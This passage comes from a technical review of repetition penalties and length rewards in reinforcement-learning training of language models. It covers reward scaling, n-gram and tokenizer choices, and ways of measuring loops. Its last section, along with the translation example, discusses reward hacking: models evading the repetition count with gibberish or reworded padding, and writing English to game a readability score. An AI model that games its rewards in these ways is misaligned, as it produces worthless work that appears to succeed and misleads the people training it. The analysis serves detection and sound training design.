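regardless of α. In training with normalised advantages, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply, so the final method leaves the normalisation out. A repetition ratio enters the reward in the same way, but nobody has published the corresponding experiment for repetition.

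*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares rewards of 0 or 1 with fractional rewards in a system that recommends lists of items. With eight responses and rewards of 0 or 1, any nonzero standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it changes little. With a fractional reward, a list containing an item that one of 40 people named could receive the same advantage as a list containing an item that all 40 named. One training run with a fractional reward broke down after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the paper describes the problem as a worst case.

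Small differences in reward also produce noisy updates. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when rewards are divided by their spread, the random error in an update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The variance is 0.0005 in the all-correct group and 0.37 in the mixed one so, other things being equal, the lower bound is more than 700 times as high in the all-correct group.

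The cancellation has a limit in practice because software usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.0001, a weight of 0.1 still leaves 96% of the full effect, while a weight of 0.001 leaves about 18%.

### Other ways to scale the rewards

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. Another is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains many prompts. A third is NVIDIA's GDPO (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies it by its weight, adds up the results and then normalises the sum over the batch. Hugging Face's software offers all three.

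The table shows the advantage each method assigns to the least repetitive correct answer in each of the two groups above, assuming those groups form the whole batch.

| Scaling | Mixed group, weight 1 | Mixed group, weight 0.1 | All correct, weight 1 | All correct, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| No division | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
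| Batch standard deviation | 1.26 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| GDPO | 1.36 | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Small differences in reward stay small when rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, or are divided by one computed over the whole batch. GDPO restores the influence of the weight but still magnifies small differences, because it normalises the repetition penalty within each group. For example, ratios of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16 produce the same normalised values as 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70.

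Tests of these remedies have given mixed results. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of common training techniques, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Removing the batch-wide standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy problems, where nearly all answers soon earned the same reward, but made little difference on hard ones. In a separate comparison, with the mean always taken over the group, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. *DLER* (2025) likewise found that when training cut responses off at a fixed length, accuracy declined under group normalisation but stayed stable under batch normalisation.

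*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, found no significant difference in performance or growth in response length between group, batch and no normalisation. But omitting the division can also fail badly. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. They averaged their results over five runs.

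| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Separate normalisation helps more when a secondary reward overwhelms the main one. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English. A language model judge preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's in 35.6% of cases, compared with 68.8% when each reward was normalised separately.

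The same approach suits a length reward paired with a repetition penalty, because padding increases both. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that opposing rewards can cancel in the sum and leave a tiny standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies noise. Suppose four wrong answers earn 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 for length and lose 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.39 for repetition. The totals are 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, and GRPO gives the most padded answer an advantage of 1.73. If each reward is normalised before summing, all four sums lie within 0.04 of zero.

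But separate normalisation does not always help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of failed training runs, describes four attempts at it, none of which beat the existing method. It attributes the failures largely to a diluted correctness signal, although one run crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory. It recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct answers.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested that idea with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. The same happened with GDPO, so cancellation cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the small effect to the length target being much easier to meet than the accuracy target. Under GDPO, giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on the AIME from 53.1%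 to 57.7%, but also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

If this remedy is applied to repetition, so that only correct answers can lose points for it, wrong answers can loop without penalty, and a length reward for wrong answers encourages such looping. The remedy also would not help in a group where every answer is correct, since all of them could still be penalized. Skipping such groups would be more direct. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, already discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong. The filter has to use correctness alone, because a graded penalty nearly always makes the total rewards differ slightly.

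### The optimum when training penalises distance from the starting model

Advantages describe a single update. To see where training ends up, it helps to consider a version of the problem with an exact solution. Many training methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a response. For one prompt and a coefficient k, training maximises

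$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; k\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

over all policies π whose probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every response:

$$R(y) - k\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - k = \text{constant}$$

Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/k}}{Z}$$

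where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/k), apart from the common rescaling.

With k = 0.1, a fixed penalty of 1 multiplies the probability of a response over the limit by exp(−10), or 0.000045, relative to an equally correct response below it. A graded penalty with a weight of 1 multiplies the probability of a response with a ratio of 0.14 by exp(−0.4), or 0.67, relative to one with a ratio of 0.10. At a ratio of 0.60, the factor is 0.0067. The graded penalty therefore lowers the probability slightly for small differences in the ratio and heavily for large ones, as its designers intend.

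The threshold leaves the relative probabilities of permitted responses unchanged. If the starting model was twice as likely to restate an equation as to leave it out, and both versions are correct and below the limit, the model at the optimum is still twice as likely to restate the equation. A graded penalty changes the relative probabilities of responses whose repetition ratios differ.

The weight of a graded penalty matters in this calculation because the exponent contains w·r/k. Halving the weight has the same effect on repetition as doubling k. But group normalisation can cancel the effect of the weight. In the all-correct group, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.022 turns the reward difference of 0.04 into 1.79, and the factor drops from 0.67 to about 0.00000002. This estimate is rough because it holds the standard deviation fixed while the policy changes, but it suggests that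 a graded penalty treats small differences mildly only if the rewards keep their original scale.

Many recent recipes leave out the KL term. Hugging Face sets the KL coefficient to zero by default, citing several studies that found the term unnecessary for GRPO, and Wang and colleagues trained without it. Lowering k from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the factor for a difference of 0.04 from 0.67 to 0.018. As k approaches zero, the optimum shifts all its probability to the highest-scoring responses.

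With a graded penalty and no KL term, the highest-reward answers are the correct ones with the least repetition, however small their advantage. With a threshold, any mixture of correct answers below it is equally good. In practice, training stops long before the model produces only the highest-reward answers, and the limit on update size slows its movement toward them. But without a KL term, nothing in the graded reward offsets the incentive to reduce the repetition ratio below 0.10.

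### How much copying a length reward makes worthwhile

A length reward changes which response scores best. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem and can produce only 3,000 tokens of fresh reasoning. It can lengthen its answer to at most 8,000 tokens by copying, and each token earns 0.0001 points. The repetition ratio is the share of tokens that are copied, ignoring the few n-grams where copies join. The table gives the total reward under three penalties.

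| Total tokens | Repetition ratio | Hard threshold at 0.4 | Graded, weight 1 | Graded, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5,100 | 0.41 | −0.49 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 6,500 | 0.54 | −0.35 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | −0.20 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Under the hard threshold, the response with the highest reward contains 2,000 copied tokens, exactly the limit. A larger penalty would not reduce this copying, because a response at the limit is not penalized. A penalty below 0.3 would lead to more copying, since the model could then get a higher reward by exceeding the limit and copying up to 8,000 tokens.

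A model that samples its tokens at random can't hit a ratio of 0.40 exactly. Under the hard threshold, a response at 0.41 loses a full point, so training should favour a safety margin below the limit. The margin has to be wider if the ratio varies more between responses. A threshold-plus-slope penalty that starts at 0.4 and rises to a maximum of 1 has the same best response in this example, but overshooting it by 100 tokens would lower the net reward by only about 0.01 points.

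The graded penalty instead sets a price for repetition. With a length reward of a per token, F fresh tokens and a total of L, the net gain from copying is

$$a(L - F) - w\,\frac{L - F}{L} = (L - F)\left(a - \frac{w}{L}\right)$$

This is positive when a·L, the length reward for a full-length response, is greater than w, the penalty's weight. Copying up to the maximum length then increases the total reward. In the table, a·L is 0.8, so a weight of 1 deters copying and a weight of 0.5 does not. When copying increases the total reward, the highest-reward response copies as much as possible.

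Each additional copied token also adds less to the penalty as the response grows, because the ratio can never exceed 1. At a weight of 1, the first copied token adds about 0.00033 points to the penalty, and the last one before 8,000 tokens adds only about 0.00005. Beyond roughly 5,500 tokens, each further copied token increases the length reward more than the penalty. A model that already pads heavily may therefore score better by padding more, even though it would score best with no padding.

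A fixed charge for every repeated token, as in Yeo and colleagues' design, avoids this falling price.

### Why a repetition penalty can change the best policy

Some additions to a reward cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. In text generation, a state is the prompt and the text so far. Each step from s to the next state s′ earns an extra reward of

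$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With γ = 1, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel when the extra rewards are added up. What remains is the potential of the final state minus that of the prompt. If every finished response has a potential of zero, each response to a prompt receives the same total, so their ranking cannot change. An agent also gains nothing by going in circles, because it has to give back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in.

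Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that an extra reward without this form will change the best policy in at least some tasks. This form is therefore the only safe choice for a developer who knows nothing about the task.

A repetition penalty lacks this form because its total depends on the response. Defining the potential as minus the repetition ratio of the text so far would penalise each repeat as it occurs, but to keep the guarantee, the software would have to add the whole penalty back at the end. GRPO gives each response a single number, so this would cancel the penalty completely. The guarantee therefore cannot hold for a penalty meant to make looping responses score worse.

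A graded penalty can lead training to favour a less accurate method even when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Suppose one method of solving a problem succeeds 80% of the time with a repetition ratio of 0.4, because it involves checking the work, and another succeeds 70% of the time with a ratio of 0.1. With a penalty weight of 1, the average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so training favours the second method. The first earns the higher average reward only if the weight is below one third. A hard threshold at 0.5 penalises neither method, so the averages stay at 0.8 and 0.7.

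A hard threshold does offer a limited guarantee. If a policy earns the highest possible task reward and never exceeds the repetition limit, it remains optimal after the penalty is added, because the penalty can only lower rewards and leaves this policy's reward unchanged. The same argument applies to a graded penalty only if an optimal policy never repeats an n-gram, and hardly any long solution avoids such repetition. The threshold's guarantee covers only the task reward. If the total reward also includes a length reward, the best policy may pad its answers even before the penalty is added.

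## How n, the tokenizer and text length decide what counts as repetition

A repetition ratio of 0.4 means little unless one knows how the software counted. The same text can have a ratio of 0.65 or 0, depending on the length and units of the n-grams. The ratio also rises as a text gets longer, even when nothing is wrong with the text. Developers settle these matters before choosing a threshold or a slope, often by accepting a default.

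### The choice of n

Suppose a model writes a 12-token sentence three times in a row, and no token occurs twice within the sentence. The 36 tokens contain 34 3-grams, 12 of them distinct, so the ratio is 1 − 12/34 = 0.65. They also contain 27 10-grams, again with 12 distinct ones, for a ratio of 0.56. The text is too short to contain any 40-grams.

For a text of L tokens that consists of one loop of p tokens, the ratio is

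$$1 - \frac{p}{L - n + 1}$$

once L reaches p + n, and zero before that. With a 12-token loop and 40-grams, the first repeat is complete at token 52, a third of the way through the fifth copy.

| Copies of the sentence | Tokens | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The choice of n therefore also determines how much repetition is tolerated. Raising n from 3 to 40 allows four full copies of this sentence with no deduction, even under a graded penalty with no threshold. For long loops, the choice of n makes little difference.

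The value of n also determines how much a copy can differ from the original and still count as repetition. If a model copies a long passage but changes every twelfth token, three quarters of the 3-grams still match, compared with a sixth of the 10-grams and none of the 40-grams. A response can follow this pattern when the model tests x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 in the same words. Such a list may be a careful check of every case or padding, and no value of n distinguishes the two.

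Wang and colleagues, who pair a length reward with a hard threshold, also had a theoretical reason to choose n. They wanted to count how often a model returns to the same state. Strictly speaking, the state is the whole text so far, which never recurs within a response, so they defined it as the last n tokens instead. With n = 1, every "the" after the first counts as a return to an old state, while nothing repeats if n is as long as the response.

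They chose n = 10 after comparing it with 6 and 15. These numbers are n-gram lengths, whereas the 6, 10 and 15 in their other experiment were limits on the number of occurrences. For each n, they plotted the number and share of distinct n-grams during training, with and without their additional rewards, and the two versions differed in the same way each time. With n = 6, repeated LaTeX, the markup for typesetting formulas, was often counted as redundancy. With n = 15, the number of distinct sequences stayed high even when the reasoning went over the same points again.

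This comparison appears to measure the same training runs with three counts, so it does not show that a model trained with n = 6 would have done worse. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often each setting was wrong. Their explanation is plausible, and n = 10 is a reasonable choice for their data, but it is not a universal one, since Pipis and colleagues needed 30-grams to single out severe loops.

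In a severe loop, the choice of n hardly affects how soon the text reaches a limit on occurrences. If the loop is 12 tokens long, a 6-gram first occurs for the eleventh time at token 126, a 10-gram at token 130 and a 15-gram at token 135. The value of n matters in ordinary text, where short sequences recur far more often than long ones.

### Words, characters and tokens

The value of n is meaningful only with a unit. Software that counts words usually splits the text at spaces, which works well enough in English but not in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. If a model writes 我不知道。 ("I don't know.") three times in a row, a program that splits at spaces treats it all as one word. There are no 3-grams, so no penalty applies, however long the loop continues.

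| Unit | Units in three copies | 3-grams | Distinct 3-grams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, split at spaces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Characters | 15 | 13 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Tokens, if the tokenizer cuts the sentence into 我, 不知道 and 。 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0.57 |

Line breaks can change the result completely, because programs that split text at spaces often split it at line breaks too. If a sentence written without spaces is repeated on ten lines, the program counts ten identical "words". These form eight 3-grams, only one of them distinct, so the repetition ratio is 0.88. Ten copies on one line count as a single "word" and form no 3-grams, so the ratio is 0. Training with such a penalty could teach the model to leave out the line breaks and keep repeating the sentence.

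Public reward functions differ in the units they count. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, a page of the manual for its training software, describes a penalty that counts 3-grams of tokens by default and calls it "tokenizer-defined and language-agnostic". SWIFT's penalty counts words, so it can work on Chinese only if the software finds word boundaries without spaces. The length-reward code in Oumi (2025), an open-source training toolkit, has a function that splits text into "tokens" at whitespace. It would count a page of Chinese without spaces or line breaks as one token.

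A penalty's name is not a reliable indication of the unit it measures. ModelScope, which publishes SWIFT, and Hugging Face both credit their repetition rewards to the paper by Yeo and colleagues. Yeo and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to every token in a repeated 40-gram, whereas both toolkits penalize the overall share of repeated n-grams, with n = 3 by default, so a developer who uses either default is not applying the penalty described in the paper.

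Counting tokens avoids the problem of missing spaces, but tokenizers cut some languages into smaller pieces than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found that Greek took between 2.3 and 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English with the tokenizers of three model families, from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

If an English word takes 1.3 tokens on average (an assumed figure), a Greek word takes about 3.1. A 3-gram then covers more than two English words but only about one Greek word, so using the same Greek word twice will often count as repetition. A surname that the tokenizer splits into five tokens contains three 3-grams, so 20 mentions contain 60, of which 57 are repeats. A single-token surname adds a repeated 3-gram only if the words around it also recur.

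A graded penalty on 3-grams of tokens would therefore penalize a Greek answer more than an English one with the same content. This may not matter much within a group of responses to one prompt, because they are usually all in the same language. But if the model can choose the language, the penalty favours English. In Greek, n would have to be about 7 to cover about as much wording as a 3-gram does in English.

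A minimum repeat length measured in characters is much more lenient in Chinese than in English. The 20-character minimum in *NPG-Muse* is about four words of English but often more than a sentence of Chinese.

The same word can sometimes be written with different token sequences, for example as one token or as two shorter ones. Hugging Face's function compares the tokens the model produced, so it does not match text that looks identical to a reader if the tokens differ.

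### Text that has to repeat itself

In computer code, formulas and tables, exact repetition is often correct. A JSON list of 50 people, each with a name and a telephone number, repeats the same labels and punctuation 50 times. If every label, value and punctuation mark counts as one unit, and no two values are the same, the list has 501 units and 499 3-grams. Of these 3-grams, 305 are distinct, so the repetition ratio is 1 − 305/499, or 0.39. A graded penalty with a weight of 1 would deduct 0.39 points from a perfect answer.

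With 10-grams, the ratio of the same list is 0. Every run of ten units includes at least one name or number, so no run occurs twice. Longer n-grams keep structured text from counting as repetition as long as something in each run varies. They do not help when a longer passage has to recur word for word, such as a standard licence notice at the top of several files or a long expression repeated from line to line in a derivation.

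A developer can also remove code and formulas before counting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this when measuring the share of Greek letters in a response, because formulas would otherwise have made Greek text look like English. But text can then escape the count if it is placed inside code or formulas. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos later wrote a reward for the language of the reasoning, they tested it against responses that put English prose inside code blocks. A repetition penalty that skips code would need the same test with repeated text inside code blocks.

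Another option is to set a separate limit for each kind of task. If correct JSON answers have repetition ratios around 0.4 and correct essays around 0.15, a single threshold of 0.3 would penalise correct JSON and allow essays twice their usual repetition.

### Why longer text has a higher ratio

The repetition ratio also rises with length in text that contains no loops. The reason is familiar from the study of vocabulary. At the start of a book, nearly every word is new. A hundred pages later, most words have already occurred, and new ones are mostly names and rare terms. Heaps' law describes this pattern. The number of distinct words V in a text of N words grows roughly as

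$$V(N) = K N^{\beta}$$

where K and β are constants for a given kind of text and β is less than 1. Sequences of words behave similarly, with β closer to 1 for longer sequences because they recur less often. Dividing by N gives the share of distinct sequences, and the repetition ratio becomes

$$1 - K N^{\beta - 1}$$

Since β − 1 is negative, the ratio rises as the text grows. The table uses K = 1.5 and β = 0.9, which are invented but reasonable values for 3-grams.

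| 3-grams in the text | Distinct 3-grams | Repetition ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 403 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 1,403 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 2,618 | 0.35 |
| 8,000 | 4,885 | 0.39 |

The style of the text is the same in every row, yet a graded penalty with a weight of 1 deducts 0.14 points more at 8,000 3-grams than at 1,000. Part of the penalty therefore in effect penalizes length. The model can reduce it by writing less, even if it repeats itself just as much per page, as may have happened in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

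Text length also affects a threshold on the ratio. With the values above, ordinary text passes a limit of 0.35 at about 4,300 3-grams, and every longer response receives the full penalty.

A limit on occurrences depends even more directly on length. A phrase that a model uses once every 700 tokens occurs about three times in a 2,000-token response and 11 times in an 8,000-token one, which exceeds Wang and colleagues' limit of ten. In their second round of training, responses could be about 12,000 tokens long, so the limit would have had to be about 15 to allow the same rate of ten occurrences per 8,000 tokens.

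Heaps' law also explains part of the fall in the share of distinct sequences that they took as a sign of padding. That part should be small for ten-token sequences, which rarely recur by accident, but measuring it would require a comparison with good text of the same length.

### Loop measures that followed length

Kirouane and Petrocheilos encountered this problem in practice. They fine-tuned four open models, one from Alibaba, one from OpenAI and two from NVIDIA, to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek. The training data contained about 59,000 examples with written-out reasoning, most of it generated by a stronger model. They kept only examples with correct final answers. Before fine-tuning, none of the 1,000 responses to Greek questions that they examined contained reasoning in Greek. Afterwards, about 98% did.

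The fine-tuned models also wrote much less. On 1,000 questions, Alibaba's original model used a median of 1,010 words of reasoning, while one of its fine-tuned versions used 150. Both were 72.9% accurate. An early analysis suggested that the fine-tuned version also looped less, by a factor of 29.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew this claim. According to them, the 29-fold difference came entirely from length. They had tried three definitions of looping, and all three correlated with response length. For a rate per token, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.85, depending on the model. For a rate within fixed-size windows, it was between 0.86 and 0.95 for models whose responses were shorter than the window. Dividing by the number of tokens did not remove the effect, because loops themselves lengthen responses.

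They then adopted a rule that any measure of behaviour with a correlation of 0.6 or more with length, positive or negative, had to be redefined or dropped. Three of their original seven measures failed this test. The rule would be useful for repetition penalties too, and it is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the correlation from a few hundred responses before training.

However, the rule can also discard a good measure. If a model loops often, its longest responses are the ones with loops, so an accurate count of loops will correlate strongly with length. The lower end of the reported range also does not support the claim that every version of the count was only a stand-in for length. In a linear fit, length accounts for about a fifth of the variation at a correlation of 0.44 and about 72% at 0.85. A high correlation is best treated as a reason to check the measure by reading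 responses.

Their replacement metric measures excess length directly. A model "overruns" on a question if its response is at least three times the median length of all their models' responses to that question. They counted only easy questions, which at least 80% of the models answered correctly, to rule out difficulty as the reason for a long response. The original models overran on 98.0% of these questions, and the fine-tuned versions overran on 0.2% to 12%.

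This comparison holds the question constant, but it measures length, not repetition. A response that tries five different methods on an easy question counts as an overrun, just like one that repeats the same method five times. The 98% also depends on which models were compared. Most were fine-tuned versions that wrote briefly, so the median was low. A model that usually writes nearly seven times as much as they do will exceed three times the median on almost every question.

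The paper still reports one count of loops, which fell from 15.0 per thousand responses to none after NVIDIA's NemotronH was fine-tuned. Length may explain less here, since the typical response had about as many tokens after fine-tuning as before. But responses that hit the length limit are the most likely to contain loops, and their share also fell, from 10.8% to 2.6%.

### The cost of suppressing repetition in Greek

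Kirouane and Petrocheilos also applied a repetition penalty during sampling, without further training. The penalty suppressed loops in both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points for the original model and 9.7 points for the fine-tuned model.

They conclude that the original model loops when it has no more useful output to produce, so removing the loops does no harm. The fine-tuned model, they argue, repeats phrases as part of its reasoning, so the penalty removes necessary steps. If this is right, a penalty that is harmless for one model can damage another of the same size and family.

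The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. The original model reasoned mostly in English and the fine-tuned one in Greek, which needs more than twice as many tokens per word. If the penalty acted on single tokens, as the common setting in Hugging Face's software does, it would have made many Greek word fragments less likely, interfering with ordinary spelling and grammar. The fine-tuned model would then have lost accuracy because it reasoned in Greek, whatever role repetition played in its arguments. Running both models in English with the same penalty would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

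It also doesn't state the type or strength of the penalty, so the 9.7-point figure is hard to apply elsewhere. Hollows found that the same setting can be nearly harmless at 1.1 and do severe damage at 1.3.

Random variation in training is a smaller concern for this result, because the same trained model was tested with and without the penalty, but it is a large concern for the general question. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Another copy of the fine-tuned model might have lost more or less than 9.7 points. Seed variation could also distort studies that compare penalties using one run each, although reinforcement learning may be more or less sensitive to the seed than fine-tuning on examples.

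In a later experiment with GRPO, they left repetition out of the reward and instead required the reasoning to contain an intermediate value other than the final answer. An earlier draft of the reward had given full marks to fluent Greek text with no calculation in it. Responses cut off by the length limit received no reward for correctness. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, compared with 22.1% in a control run with random rewards. The reward did not favour long responses, so the model had little reason to pad, and the experiment does not show whether such a requirement would still work with a reward for length.

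### Other ways to measure repetition

The simplest correction for length is to calculate the ratio in fixed-size windows, such as 600 tokens, and average the results. Every full window contains the same number of n-grams, so the effect that Heaps' law describes no longer grows with the length of the response. But a response shorter than the window still gets the uncorrected ratio, which is where Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the highest correlations. The method also misses repeats that are further apart than the window length.

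Another approach compares responses at equal length. Cutting all of them to their first 1,000 tokens is easy, but loops tend to come late, so the cut often removes what the developer wants to measure. A better version keeps the full response and subtracts the ratio that one would expect at its length:

$$\text{excess repetition} = r(y) - \bar{r}(L)$$

Here r(y) is the ratio of the response y, and r̄(L) is the average ratio of sound responses with L tokens. On the hypothetical curve above, a ratio of 0.45 exceeds the average by 0.20 at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.06 at 8,000.

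The expected ratio has to come from text known to be free of loops, such as checked solutions. If a developer calculates it from all of a model's responses, and most of the longest ones are loops, the expected ratio at that length will be that of a loop, and the worst responses will appear normal. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this problem when they warn against dividing a quantity by length if that quantity itself increases length.

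Measuring the longest repeated string, as Xin and colleagues did, removes the need to choose n. A bracket or short phrase that recurs many times barely affects the result, but 100 different sentences that each occur twice barely affect it either.

Compression does not require a choice of n either. LZ77, the method behind many compression programs, replaces a repeated passage with a short instruction to go back a certain distance and copy a certain number of units, so more repetitive text compresses to a smaller size. *LZ Penalty* builds a sampling penalty from the lengths of these instructions. It reports that the penalty lets open reasoning models use greedy decoding without degenerate loops or loss of ability. This claim is about generation, and none of the training recipes described earlier uses compression in its reward.

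The next table applies several of these measures to four artificial texts: the 12-token sentence written three times, an 800-token passage written ten times, the JSON list of 50 people, and 100 different 12-token sentences, each written twice in a row. In every text except the JSON list, tokens recur only where a sentence or passage is repeated. The compression row gives the share of units that LZ77 would copy from earlier text in runs of at least three.

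| Measure | Sentence, 3 times | Passage, 10 times | JSON list | 100 sentences, twice each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, n = 3 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Ratio, n = 10 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Ratio, n = 40 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio, n = 3, in windows of 600 tokens | 0.65 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Longest repeated string, as a share of length | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Share copied by LZ77 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

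Fixed windows completely miss the most serious fault in the table, the ten copies of a long passage. Compression catches every copied sentence but rates the correct JSON list as more repetitive than the sentence that occurs three times. It also still depends on length, because a longer text has more earlier material to copy from. The ratio for n = 10 does best here, since it is high for both loops, zero for the list and low but above zero for the doubled sentences. It would do less well in a language where ten tokens cover only three words.

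Instead of measuring repetition, a developer can count the responses that reach the length limit without an answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos also report this count and value it because it involves no judgement about wording. But it depends heavily on the limit. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, Alibaba's original model failed to finish 670 of 1,000 responses and scored 20.8%. With 4,096 tokens it scored 77.2%, so most of the unfinished responses were long but not endless.

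## Whether penalised models stop repeating or evade the count

When a developer adds a repetition penalty and the repetition ratio falls, there are three possible explanations. The model may have replaced its loops with useful work, in which case it should do better at the task. It may have dropped repetition that it needed, in which case it should do worse. Or it may be evading the count by writing text that is as worthless as a loop but contains few repeated n-grams.

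### Telling the outcomes apart

Yeo and colleagues' penalised model became more accurate, which suggests that it was doing useful work. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek model lost 9.7 points of accuracy when a sampling penalty suppressed its loops, so it may have needed some of that repetition. HAPO's losses may be similar, but Huang and colleagues did not report whether repetition fell.

The repetition ratio falls in all three cases, so the table shows the expected results of other measurements. Evasion has two columns because gibberish and reworded padding affect these measurements differently.

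| Measurement | Useful work replaces loops | Needed repetition disappears | Evasion by gibberish | Evasion by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition ratio | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Accuracy | Rises | Falls | Falls | Changes little |
| Perplexity under the original model | Normal | Normal or slightly high | Very high | Normal |
| Different ideas in the response | More | As many or fewer | None | Few for the length |

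Accuracy is the most important measure, but it doesn't reveal padding in wrong answers. A length reward for wrong answers encourages padding mainly on problems that the model can't solve, where accuracy is zero whether the model pads or not. If accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, the other 37% of responses could still consist largely of disguised padding. A developer who wants to find it has to examine the wrong answers separately.

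Gibberish is easy to detect because it has high perplexity under the model from before reinforcement learning. Unusually low perplexity can be a sign of loops, which are easy to predict. But a paragraph that restates the previous one in new words is hard to detect this way, because its perplexity is similar to that of ordinary prose.

A second repetition count that the reward doesn't use can help detect evasion. A model trained against repeated 3-grams might learn to copy a passage while changing every third word. None of the 3-grams would match the original, but a third of the 2-grams still would.

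### Rewarding distinct sequences directly

The clearest case of gaming comes from Wang, Yan and colleagues, who used distinct ten-token sequences as a stand-in for the ideas in a response, reasoning that meaning lies mostly in short, local patterns of words. When they rewarded the number of distinct sequences directly, the number rose sharply, but the model soon began to write random characters and LaTeX symbols unrelated to the problem. Accuracy dropped significantly, although the paper gives only curves, without exact figures.

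The number of distinct n-grams, D, depends on both length and repetition:

$$D = N(1 - r)$$

where N is the number of all n-grams in the response and r is the repetition ratio. Random characters do well on both counts. An alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰ different sequences of ten, so practically none will recur, and the model can continue until it reaches the length limit.

The next table compares three wrong answers under invented settings. The novelty reward adds 0.0001 points per distinct 10-gram, the graded penalty equals the repetition ratio, and the hard threshold deducts 0.6 if any 10-gram occurs more than ten times.

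| Wrong answer | All 10-grams | Distinct 10-grams | Novelty reward | Graded penalty | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attempt | 3,000 | 2,900 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 20-token sentence in a loop | 8,000 | 20 | 0.002 | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| Random characters | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

All three schemes give the loop the lowest score. The novelty reward scores random characters 0.51 points higher than a real attempt, while the graded penalty scores them only 0.03 higher and the hard threshold no higher. Ordinary text already scores close to zero, the best possible score under a penalty, so a model gains little by abandoning it. The novelty reward, however, keeps rising with every new sequence.

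Rewarding the share of distinct n-grams, 1 − r, is equivalent to a graded penalty on repetition, because the two differ only by a constant 1 and so produce the same advantages. Lagutin and colleagues used this reward without much increase in perplexity, though the ordinary training they mixed in probably helped preserve the model's language. The novelty reward is easier to game because it counts the total number of distinct n-grams instead of their share, so it also rewards length.

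A graded penalty can still create some of the same incentive to write gibberish, especially with short n-grams. If a sound solution has a 3-gram ratio of 0.25, gibberish scores 0.25 points higher on that term. A correct answer is usually worth more than that, but on a problem the model never solves, the reward may have no other term to offset gibberish's advantage.

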